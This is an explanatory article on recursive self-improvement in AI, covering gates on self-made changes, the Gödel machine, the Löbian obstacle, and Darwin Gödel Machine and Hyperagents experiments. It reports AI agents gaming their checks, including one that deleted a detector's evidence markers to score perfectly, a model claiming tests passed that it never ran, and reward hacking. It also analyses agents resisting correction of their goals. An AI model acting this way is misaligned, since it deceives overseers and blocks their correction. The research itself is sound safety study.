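# Safety, speed, autonomy and human guidance in self-modifying AI

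## What self-modification is, and what is traded against what

Self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to its own code, weights, memory or improvement procedure, or to the training of its successor. (Weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training.) A single change matters little, so researchers mostly study the improvement loop, in which a system proposes a change, something checks it, the change is kept or rejected, and the process repeats from the result. If each gain also makes the system better at finding the next one, the loop is called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. In full RSI, no human takes part.

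The idea of machines improving on their own design is much older than any system that could attempt it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people in every such activity could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and people would need to invent nothing further, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge quotes that condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and objects that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

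Parts of the self-improvement loop are now ordinary engineering, and writers disagree about which parts count as recursive self-improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the term to any process in which AI contributes to AI research and development and the improved systems then contribute more. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also requires the system to revise the mechanism that produces its revisions and then use the revised mechanism, though a person may approve the changes. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates a set of levels proposed by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The lowest is self-modification that improves nothing, such as a computer virus rewriting its own code. Above that are systems that improve within a fixed framework, and at the top are systems that improve their own ability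 to improve. According to the same paper, no deployed system has convincingly reached the top level.

None of these definitions requires a single program that rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a self-improvement loop can include AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure, so anyone who claims self-improvement has to state how much the people do and at which point.

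### What a system can change

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model's weights plus a scaffold. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the ordinary code, prompts and tools around the model.

The scaffold is the easiest part to edit because it is text. AIDE², the system in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), is a research agent that rewrites its own code. It proposes a modification, runs the modified version on a suite of AI research tasks, and keeps the versions that do best on hidden evaluations. The strongest version matched or beat a production agent that human engineers had built. On a separate family of tasks, the rate of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score should measure, fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected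 for this.

Changing the weights takes a training run, and the system can supply the data for it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) lists STaR among the methods that work this way. In STaR, a language model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a filter discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer, and the model trains on the rest. Only the answer key comes from outside. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slower and more expensive but more stable, and scaffold updates as faster and easier to reverse. This difference matters for safety as much as for speed, because an engineer can delete a bad instruction from a prompt but can't remove a bad habit from the weights as easily.

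The improvement procedure is whatever produces and selects the changes. Pu and colleagues distinguish it from other things an agent can modify with the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent could change its scaffold by adding an instruction to its prompt to run the tests before submitting. It could change its rule for picking past attempts for training so that more corrected examples are included, which would alter every later set of weights. Or it could change how it revises that rule, by trying several candidate rules and keeping the one that trains the best agent instead of adjusting the rule directly from a count of failures. On their definition, only this last change makes the process recursive, because only it alters how later revisions are made.

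It is hard to establish whether a new improvement procedure is better than the old one, and few studies have tested this properly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, coded the full text of 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own systems as RSI. Of those 90, 26 claimed a better improvement procedure. Only four of the 26 ran a swap test, which isolates the procedure's effect by applying the old and new procedures to the same starting system, with the same budget, and comparing the successors they produce. Another 19 offered some related comparison, but a better result there may come from the procedure having a better system to work on. Most published claims that a loop has made itself faster are therefore unproven, whatever the final scores. Only 22% of the 90 studies evaluated two or more reruns of the full loop.

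The procedure includes the evaluators that judge changes, and a system that can edit its evaluators can raise its score by making the evaluation easier. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers, think safety matters most in loops that run without human review and modify their own evaluators. Such loops are still rare in the literature.

A system can also change the training of its successor, a new model that a later training run will produce. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests a skill that this requires. It gives agents ten research code repositories, each with a model and an algorithm that trains it, and asks them to improve the algorithm. Agents have four hours to write code and twelve to run it. On a scale where the existing algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible one 1.0, the best system reached 0.250 and the average over all configurations was 0.166. Of the 263 submissions that changed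 anything, 141 did not change how the model learns. More reasoning effort mostly made agents attempt such changes more often, raising the share of submissions that included them from 8% to 64%. These results are from August 2026, and agents in this field improve quickly.

### How strictly, and by whom

A gate is whatever determines whether a proposed change is kept. It may be a proof, as in the Gödel machine of 2003, or a benchmark test, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. It may also be a person or a classifier, a model that sorts changes into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A gate's true positive rate is the share of good changes it lets through, and its false acceptance rate is the share of harmful changes it lets through.

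*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in the fully general case, no gate that always decides whether to accept a change can separate real improvements from other changes without error, though designers can guarantee this by limiting the evaluation and the number of proposals. In practice, a loop that repeatedly selects changes against the same test data ends up keeping changes that fit the quirks of the data, so its test scores become a poor measure of improvement. The audit by Chen and colleagues cites one remedy, a statistical gate called REUSE, which cut the share of false promotions (changes that a loop keeps although they improve nothing) from as much as 20.7% to zero in live experiments.

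Safety competes with speed here because stricter checks usually take longer and reject some good changes along with the harmful ones. Developers can also slow a loop with a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which nobody may use a new model to improve future models. This doesn't require judging any particular change. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a 14-day waiting period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

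Self-modifying systems also differ in who proposes changes, who judges them and who sets their direction. A loop is human-gated if a person must approve a change before it takes effect. Chen, Wang and Qu sort loops into three groups by how much people are still involved. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal judges the changes, while people audit the outcome and decide on deployment. In the third, closed loops, there is no human review. Nearly all the papers they surveyed fall into the second group. Their scale records who validates a change but not how well. For a similar reason, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other systems that act in the physical world, lists human involvement and the evaluator's independence as separate entries.

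The strictness of the check on changes can vary independently of the system's autonomy. AIDE² chooses its own changes but still has to pass hidden evaluations. The Gödel machine would need no human approval and would be stricter than any human reviewer. Conversely, a process that requires human approval has a false acceptance rate of 100% if the team lead approves every change without reading it. Autonomy can weaken the check when the system grades its own work. In a self-play study described in the audit by Chen and colleagues, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while accuracy on a hidden measure stayed the same.

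Drift is a gradual loss of safe or intended behaviour over successive changes, without an attacker. It can get past a gate that works as intended, because each change may look harmless to a reviewer who sees only one at a time. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that even benign retraining, or simply accumulating experience, can weaken a system's safety.

Saving people's time is not the only argument for autonomy. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) defines autonomy as improvement without ongoing human annotation or correction, and argues that human supervision is becoming a limit because expert data are growing scarce and because, once a model exceeds people in some domain, their feedback may no longer tell it how to improve. This is a good argument about judging answers, but a weaker one about choosing what to improve. Chen, Wang and Qu note that choosing which criteria are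 worth the effort comes before any verifier can check whether a change meets them, and they count this among the reasons people remain in the loop.

Outsiders can easily overlook how much people contribute to a self-modifying system. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, generated and tested its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues attribute much of its practical success to the user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. They follow an interpretation that their co-author Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1987.

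The usual measure of AI's contribution is AI R&D acceleration, meaning how much faster AI capabilities improve because AI does part of the research and development. According to The Straits Times, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. That figure is for people and AI working together, and it does not predict what AI would achieve alone.

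### A gated loop in numbers

In this hypothetical example, a loop proposes one change an hour. Of these changes, 10% are good, 2% are harmful, and the rest make no difference. With no check, the loop keeps every change, so it adds 2.4 good changes and 0.48 harmful ones a day.

If the loop adds a three-hour check that passes 80% of the good changes and 5% of the harmful ones, each cycle takes four hours, one to propose and three to check, so the loop gets through six proposals a day. Each day it keeps 6 × 10% × 80% = 0.48 good changes and 6 × 2% × 5% = 0.006 harmful ones. This is one-fifth as many good changes and one-eightieth as many harmful ones as without the check. A harmful change now gets in about twice a year instead of about every two days.

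Most of the lost speed comes from waiting for the check, and only a little from good changes that the check wrongly rejects. The longer cycle alone cuts the number of good changes to a quarter. This loss shrinks if checks can run in parallel. With three under way at any time, the loop can keep proposing a change every hour.

| Illustrative loop | No check | One check at a time | Three checks in parallel |
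|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals handled per day | 24 | 6 | 24 |
| Good changes kept per day | 2.4 | 0.48 | 1.92 |
| Harmful changes kept per day | 0.48 | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| Harmful changes per 100 good ones | 20 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The parallel loop gives up only a fifth of the good changes and keeps out 95% of the harmful ones. It needs three times the checking capacity of a single checker, which is easier to provide with test suites than with experienced engineers. It also assumes that proposals are largely independent. While a check runs, the loop works from a version that lacks the changes still under review, so parallel checks help much less when each proposal has to build on the last.

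The trade-off can also weaken because harmful changes take time to fix. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which tasks with self-signed security certificates contaminated the benchmark of a self-modifying coding agent. The agent added a standing instruction to bypass certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after the loop had continued on a clean benchmark. By then, a repair means finding the fault, removing it and redoing whatever depended on it.

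Suppose that in the illustrative loop every harmful change that gets in eventually takes L hours of this kind, during which the loop stands still. On average, the unchecked loop then takes 1 + 0.02L hours per proposal and gains 0.1 good changes. The loop with one check at a time takes 4 + 0.001L hours and gains 0.08. The two are equally fast when L is about 213 hours, or nine days. If a harmful change takes more time than that, the checked loop is faster as well as safer. With the three checks in parallel, the break-even point falls to about 13 hours.

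## The Gödel machine: no change without a proof

The checks in the example above still let some harmful changes through. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a stricter check. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has proved mathematically that the rewrite serves its goal better than carrying on unchanged. People write the goal and the starting assumptions, but they don't approve the rewrites. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal statement can refer to itself. It is a theoretical design, which Ren and colleagues call the "theoretical ceiling" of self-improvement.

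### From axioms to a rewrite

The machine begins with two programs that share its computing time, and it can rewrite both. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, however poor. The other searches for proofs.

The search starts from axioms, formal statements that the designers supply and the machine treats as true. Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory. Reward axioms define what counts as reward and the resources each computation uses. Environment axioms describe what the designers know or assume about how the world responds. They may specify only that it follows an unknown probability distribution from a given set. Other axioms specify the machine's initial code, including the proof searcher, and supply ordinary arithmetic, logic and probability theory.

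The designers also write the goal as a utility function, u, which assigns a number to the state of the machine and its world. Schmidhuber's standard choice is the total reward that the machine can expect between now and the end of its life at time T:

u = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) ]

Here r is the reward at each time step, and E is the average over the ways the world might turn out. The axioms specify the resources that computation uses, so u accounts for those used by the proof search.

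The proof searcher runs many small programs, each of which can write a candidate rewrite and try to build a proof about it. A program can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what part of the memory currently contains, so it can't slip in an invalid step. When a program asks for a check, the machine tests whether the last line of the proof has this form:

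u(run the rewrite at time t) > u(don't run it at time t, and keep searching)

If the machine proves that switching to a rewrite at time t has higher expected utility than not switching, and t hasn't passed yet, it runs the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher, the axioms or even the utility function.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes the possibility that a machine that keeps searching might find a better rewrite later, so a proof of the inequality shows that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another. Under Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, this holds for any utility function that designers can formalise, provided the axioms are consistent. Because u extends to the end of the machine's life, the proof also has to cover whatever the new code will do, including any rewrites of its own.

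The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. It holds even for a machine that searches for its entire lifetime and changes nothing. If the axioms are true and "harmful" means lowering expected utility, the proof requirement has a false acceptance rate of zero, but its true positive rate could be anything, including zero.

### What a proof costs

Some rewrites are easy to prove useful. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. Installing it takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, and the proof only has to show that installing it is better than not installing it, without calculating how good either option is.

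It is much harder to prove that new weights for a neural network are better than the old ones. That depends on future tasks, and nobody can write axioms that describe, say, what people will ask a chatbot next year precisely enough for such a proof. Schmidhuber answers doubts about proof in an uncertain world by saying that the axioms can include probabilities, and that the machine learning literature contains many proofs about methods for uncertain settings. But those proofs mostly show how a method behaves under stated assumptions, and seldom establish that one particular set of weights will outperform another on real tasks.

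Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so the machine may have to pass over real improvements even with unlimited computing power. People do a great deal without proofs by trying a change, measuring the result and keeping it if it helps. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm worked this way, undoing self-modifications that had not led to faster reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses this trial-and-error approach. This weakens Schmidhuber's argument that the limit shouldn't worry anyone because people can't do much where no proof exists either.

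Even when a proof exists, finding it can take extremely long. The initial searcher gives each small program a share of the computing time in proportion to its starting probability, P, which falls as programs get longer. Schmidhuber shows that the search takes at most a constant multiple of the time that a fast program would need alone, but the constant is of the order of 1/P. If the right program has 20 instructions, each drawn with equal probability from a set of 16, P is about one in 10²⁴. Even if this program needs only 1,000 steps to write its proof, a computer that executes 10¹⁵ steps a second would take roughly 38,000 years to find it. The machine could speed up the searcher by rewriting it, but it would first have to find a proof for that rewrite with the slow searcher.

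Testing is slow too. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, considers it the most time-consuming part of self-improvement and expects the amount of testing to grow exponentially with the system's complexity. He cites a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1% improvement in a chess engine takes more than 10,000 games against the old version, about a day on a home computer. If anything, this is too few. In his example the new engine wins 5,050 games and loses 4,950. Unlike a proof, this result leaves doubt, because an engine no better than the old one would do at least as well about one time in six.

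Turchin also describes an "optimization trap", in which the expected gains from self-improvement are so large that an AI never returns to its original task. The Gödel machine takes into account the time it spends searching, so it can reduce that time, but only after proving that this is worthwhile.

A proof is also only as reliable as its axioms. If the hardware axioms leave out a fault in a memory chip, or the environment axioms rule out something that then happens, the machine can prove a rewrite beneficial and be wrong. Schmidhuber accepts that all physical hardware makes errors and suggests a version whose theorems hold only with some probability. That version would no longer have a zero false acceptance rate.

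The utility function can mislead as well. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) analyses learners that make a change only if they can prove it raises their immediate utility. Such a learner can keep widening the range of patterns it can fit until it no longer learns reliably from its data. The Gödel machine also counts later utility, so it would reject these changes if its axioms let it predict the damage.

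### Approving a successor that reasons the same way

Some of the most valuable rewrites would give the machine a better proof searcher, but these run into a logical difficulty. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) call it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. They study agents that approve building other agents much like themselves, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor.

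Suppose that a parent system acts only if a formal system, T, proves that the action is safe, and that it is considering a child that follows the same rule. The parent can't check all the child's future actions in advance, because a child whose every action it could foresee would be no smarter than the parent. It has to reason about the child in general terms, which Fallenstein and Soares, in a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call Vingean reflection. The argument would go like this:

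1. The child will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves safe is safe.
3. Therefore the child's actions will be safe.

The parent reasons in T, so T has to prove step 2, but T can't. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. So if T could prove step 2, then for any action it proves unsafe, it would also prove that the action is safe, and so contradict itself.

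The parent could instead approve a child that reasons in a weaker system that T can prove sound. But that child could only approve a grandchild that reasons in an even weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

Schmidhuber writes that a proof in favour of one rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites that the first one affects. That is right whenever such a proof exists, but Löb's theorem makes one hard to find if the new code will also act on proofs in the same system. The optimality theorem doesn't help the machine here, because it assumes that the axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the machine can't prove this from the axioms themselves.

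Researchers have proposed several ways around the obstacle. A forum post, *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, describes the dilemma that the strongest repairs make the system inconsistent, while weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. For example, an agent that has to press a button at some point can put it off if it can rely on its successor to press it. Every successor can do the same, so the button is never pressed.

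According to another post, *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, two constructions avoid both failures. In "parametric polymorphism", the proofs contain an unspecified number that drops by one with each successor, so every generation can use the same reasoning without fully vouching for its own system. The "consistency waterfall" uses an endless series of theories, each able to prove the next one consistent. The post doesn't present either as a final solution.

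Another way out is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this. In the paper, one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. The paper's agents follow updateless decision theory, so they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation.

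If such an agent chooses its whole policy at once, and its utility depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. For every policy that includes self-modification, there is an equally good one that produces the same behaviour without it. But this agent has already worked out all its responses, so it never has to decide whether to trust a smarter successor.

Demski and colleagues have to assume that the separate choices of an agent that decides one situation at a time never work against each other, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They show how it can fail with an agent that has to choose a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its other choice. The agent receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it picks red too and gets $5 instead of $10.

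People make plans that depend on their own later decisions, and hire experts whose reasoning they can't follow, without proof that either will turn out well. The obstacle is therefore an objection to demanding proof, not to self-improvement itself. The argument for demanding proof anyway is that small risks add up. If each of a million changes independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous error, the chance of at least one such error is about 63%.

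### Keeping a goal, right or wrong

A perfect proof preserves the utility function that the designers wrote, which may not be what they meant. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one pleasurable action forever as fast as possible. In such an environment, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. The machine may also replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better as measured by the old one.

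This rule resembles Omohundro's 2008 argument that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, because a system is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions pursue it too. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument and found that it holds only if the agent anticipates how a modification will change its own later behaviour and judges the results by its current utility function.

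Their example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function, which rewards winning, with one that always returns the maximum of 1. As an illustration, suppose the agent averages a reward of 0.6 per step while it plays properly and 0.1 once it has no reason to play well, and each step counts for 10% less than the one before. A steady reward is then worth ten times its value per step.

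| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Behaviour it predicts after using the bug | Value of playing on | Value of using the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The current one | Plays as before | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The current one | Plays badly | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may alter or damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses, and Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy it might switch to does as well as its original policy, measured by its original utility function. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations. The Gödel machine resembles the realistic agent, because its proofs use the current utility function and must account for what the new code will do.

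The result assumes that the agent knows how each action will change it. It also doesn't cover an agent that keeps its utility function but tampers with the information the function receives, for instance by altering the chess program to report wins. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau modelled this kind of tampering in 2011. They also studied self-modifying agents that year, and Wang and colleagues cite that work for reward hacking and self-termination, two ways in which such agents go wrong.

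Turchin describes a practical dilemma for a self-improving AI. It risks halting if it edits its own code while running, but if it builds an improved copy instead, the copy may rebel.

Goal preservation becomes a danger when the goal is wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function, because the correction is a loss by its current function. An agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value may modify itself to stop learning, and one that explores to find out about the world may modify itself to stop exploring. This is a serious weakness of proof as a safety measure. Requiring a proof protects the written goal from human correction as well as from harmful changes, so the designers have to get the goal right before the machine starts.

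### The last decision people make

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) makes a similar point about the AI that companies are building now. Some researchers hope that AI will take over aligning later, more capable AI with human values. Conitzer welcomes some help from AI but thinks that fully automating alignment research is a contradiction in terms. Building the AI that does this research would be the last alignment work people do, and everything after that would depend on whether they aligned that AI correctly. He allows one possible exception, an AI that could simulate human beings faithfully and so keep getting their input, but this isn't feasible today.

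He offers no method for passing values to successors, and doubts that people know what they would be preparing for. RSI might produce a much stronger version of today's AI, or AI that acts independently in the physical world but still reasons in ways people can follow. It might also produce AI whose concepts people can't understand. People couldn't give such an AI useful guidance even if it asked, much as a dog can't advise its owner on which country to move to.

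Human approval may not help much either. Conitzer expects that judges already tend to defer to fairly simple programs that label defendants as high-risk. People would find it harder still to overrule a superhuman AI that vouches for an even more capable successor. Like the parent system in the Löbian obstacle, they would have to trust reasoning that they can't check in detail.

Conitzer also models the decision to start RSI as a game between two developers. A developer that starts gains 1, and each RSI process causes expected damage r to both. If the damage from two processes adds up, each developer does better by starting when r is below 1. But when r is above 1/2, both are better off if neither starts than if both do. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 1/2 and 1. When r is above 1, starting is a mistake whatever the other developer does.

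The game changes if a second process adds no risk, for example because RSI either always ends in disaster or never does. If r is above 1, neither developer then gains by starting alone, but once one has started, the other might as well start too. Conitzer compares them to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark, but the tenants should be able to agree to light none. He worries that the comparison makes the risks of RSI sound better understood than they are.

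## The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents: tests in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine is an AI agent that rewrites its own code by trial and error. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped Schmidhuber's demand for a proof that each change helps, because they consider this impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. A new testing tool, for example, might help one coding agent but hinder another that runs on a different model. Their system instead scores each new version by how many programming tasks it solves. It also keeps an archive of old versions, so new versions can branch from earlier ones.

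### One cycle

The run starts with a single coding agent, a simple scaffold around a language model. It can run terminal commands and view or overwrite whole files, but it has no tool for editing part of a file. Each cycle produces a new agent from one in the archive.

The system begins by choosing a parent. An agent's chance depends on its test score, α, a fraction between 0 and 1, and on the number n of working children it already has:

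weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent's probability of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents that the system has rarely used as parents. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.047 for a childless agent that solves 20% of them. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two agents are about equally likely to be selected. Every agent without a perfect score has some chance of selection.

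A second language model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one improvement, written like a request to a software engineer, and the parent makes the change in its own codebase to produce the child. Because o1 also sees the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, a careless proposal could leak answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore told o1 to propose improvements that would help on any project, and they found no sign of memorised solutions when they read the logs and code changes.

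Next, the child attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more. On SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the best two in the archive gets another 140. This saves money on weak agents but leaves their scores imprecise. A score of 40% on 60 tasks has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

Finally, the system adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, and discards it otherwise. The child doesn't have to beat its parent. A low score only makes it less likely to become a parent itself. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the agents the system generated could edit a codebase.

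Agents can rewrite their prompts, tools and way of working, but not the language model, which stays frozen. They also cannot change the benchmark, the archive's admission rule, the formula for choosing parents or the instructions o1 follows when proposing improvements.

### What 80 iterations achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, which has programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions with parts switched off.

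| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the version where the starting agent makes every change, the agents improve but the one modifying them does not. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so nearly two-thirds of the gain was possible without recursion. The remaining 11 points are the best evidence that agents that became better at programming also became better at modifying themselves.

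The archive mattered even more. Without it, a bad change leaves a worse agent to make the next one. The SWE-bench score rose by only three points in that setup. Always choosing the best agent as parent didn't work well either. In the full SWE-bench run, two of the final agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A gate that required an improvement at every step would have cut off this line of descent. Strict checking can therefore reject changes that are useful only because later changes build on them, and a true positive rate doesn't measure that loss.

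The Polyglot score of 38% is somewhat inflated because the system selected its best agent on the same 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The result seems repeatable, as three runs on the 50 tasks averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for each of two other versions, one without an archive and one in which the starting agent makes every change. Most of the money probably went on testing, even though tests are far cheaper than proofs. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of 60 SWE-bench tasks at $350, so testing the 41 or so agents that could edit code would cost about $14,000.

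For this price, the system performed about as well as published agents designed by people. OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced at the time, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. Many of the changes the system found would be familiar to a programmer, such as viewing selected lines of a file and replacing a piece of text instead of the whole file. The final agent also rejects its own solution if it is empty or changes only test files, and tries up to three times.

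Some of these improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the final SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, where the system had developed its agent with o3-mini, the final agent beat the starting agent by only 1.2 points when both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but it is weak. The changes may mostly have compensated for weaknesses that the Claude models didn't have.

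SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. In September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The rise from 20% to 50% is still an improvement, because both agents used the same model and faced the same tests. But it is harder to tell how much of the rise comes from better programming, since a better scaffold can also help a model reproduce solutions it has seen before.

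The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from researchers at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, tries to choose better parents. As the two dips show, an agent's own score is an imperfect guide to what its descendants will achieve, so the system rates each agent by its clade, which is the agent together with its descendants. Ren and colleagues describe this measure as an approximation to the ideal of the original Gödel machine. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system's designers prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the measure's true value would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate that value from the descendants it has already tested. With GPT-5 as its model, an agent from this system solved 57.0% of the tasks on a smaller version of SWE-bench, matching the best human-designed agents.

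### An agent that defeated its own check

Zhang and colleagues also gave the Darwin Gödel Machine a goal other than programming, which was to develop agents that didn't make up tool calls. When its input was very long, the language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call instead of making a real one. In one log, it reported that it had run six tests and all had passed, although it had run nothing.

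The researchers measured progress with a detector for imitated tool calls. The agent's code inserted special markers into its records whenever it used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that the model had imitated a tool call. An agent could score up to 1 for making no false claims of this kind, and up to 2 if it also used tools whenever it called the model. Each agent attempted only three tasks, because an agent that made false claims on one would probably make them on the others.

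In 150 iterations, one line of agents legitimately reached a score of 1.67, partly by recording tool use more carefully and removing invented results. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had disobeyed its instructions and removed the markers the detector relied on, so the detector found nothing even though the agent still made false claims.

The cheating agent had the highest score in the archive, so a loop that simply deployed its highest-scoring agent would have deployed this one. Zhang and colleagues write only that they "observed" the cheating, and they print the code change responsible. They don't mention any automatic test that caught it, so the discovery seems to have depended on people looking at what the agent had done.

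The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, which cheated more often when they could see it. But hiding it wasn't enough, because the detector relied on records that the agent's own code produced. To keep a check out of an agent's control, designers also have to protect the evidence that the check uses.

This can happen without any intention to deceive. If removing the evidence and solving the problem would both raise the score, selection favours whichever change raises it more, and removing the evidence is often easier.

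### What the safeguards did

All the agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits their effect on the host computer. They had restricted network access and strict time limits, and could change only their own Python code. The researchers also monitored scores and code changes. The archive records which agent produced which change, so the researchers could trace a fault to its origin and return to an earlier version.

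These precautions limit the damage that a bad change can do but don't stop the system from accepting it, and no person had to approve a change before it took effect. Zhang and colleagues report no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. That is more reassuring about the sandbox than about the self-modification loop, since the goal was narrow and the models of the time were much weaker than today's.

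The $22,000 estimate doesn't list the safeguards separately. A sandbox and a time limit probably add little to the cost of the model calls. The archive lets people read the changes, but doing so is a bigger burden, at least on their time, because an 80-iteration run generates 80 new agents and a single modification can exceed a hundred lines of code.

### Hyperagents: editing the improvement procedure

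The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself because its test tasks and its self-modification both involve programming. Getting better at other tasks, such as writing poetry, doesn't by itself make an agent better at writing code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the improvement procedure editable too. Its system builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine and was developed by some of the same researchers.

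A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent performs tasks, and the meta agent modifies both the task agent and itself. Hyperagents drop the fixed instructions for proposing improvements. At the start, the meta agent receives only a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code, along with the location of past results and the number of iterations left.

Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents on two tasks outside programming. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In robot reward design, it writes the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised by designing rewards for walking and were then tested on designing rewards for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on tasks the agents hadn't seen, from five runs of 100 iterations each.

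| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much better the agents became at judging papers. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Random guesses in the right format would be correct about half the time, so the improvement in judgement is closer to 0.2 than 0.7.

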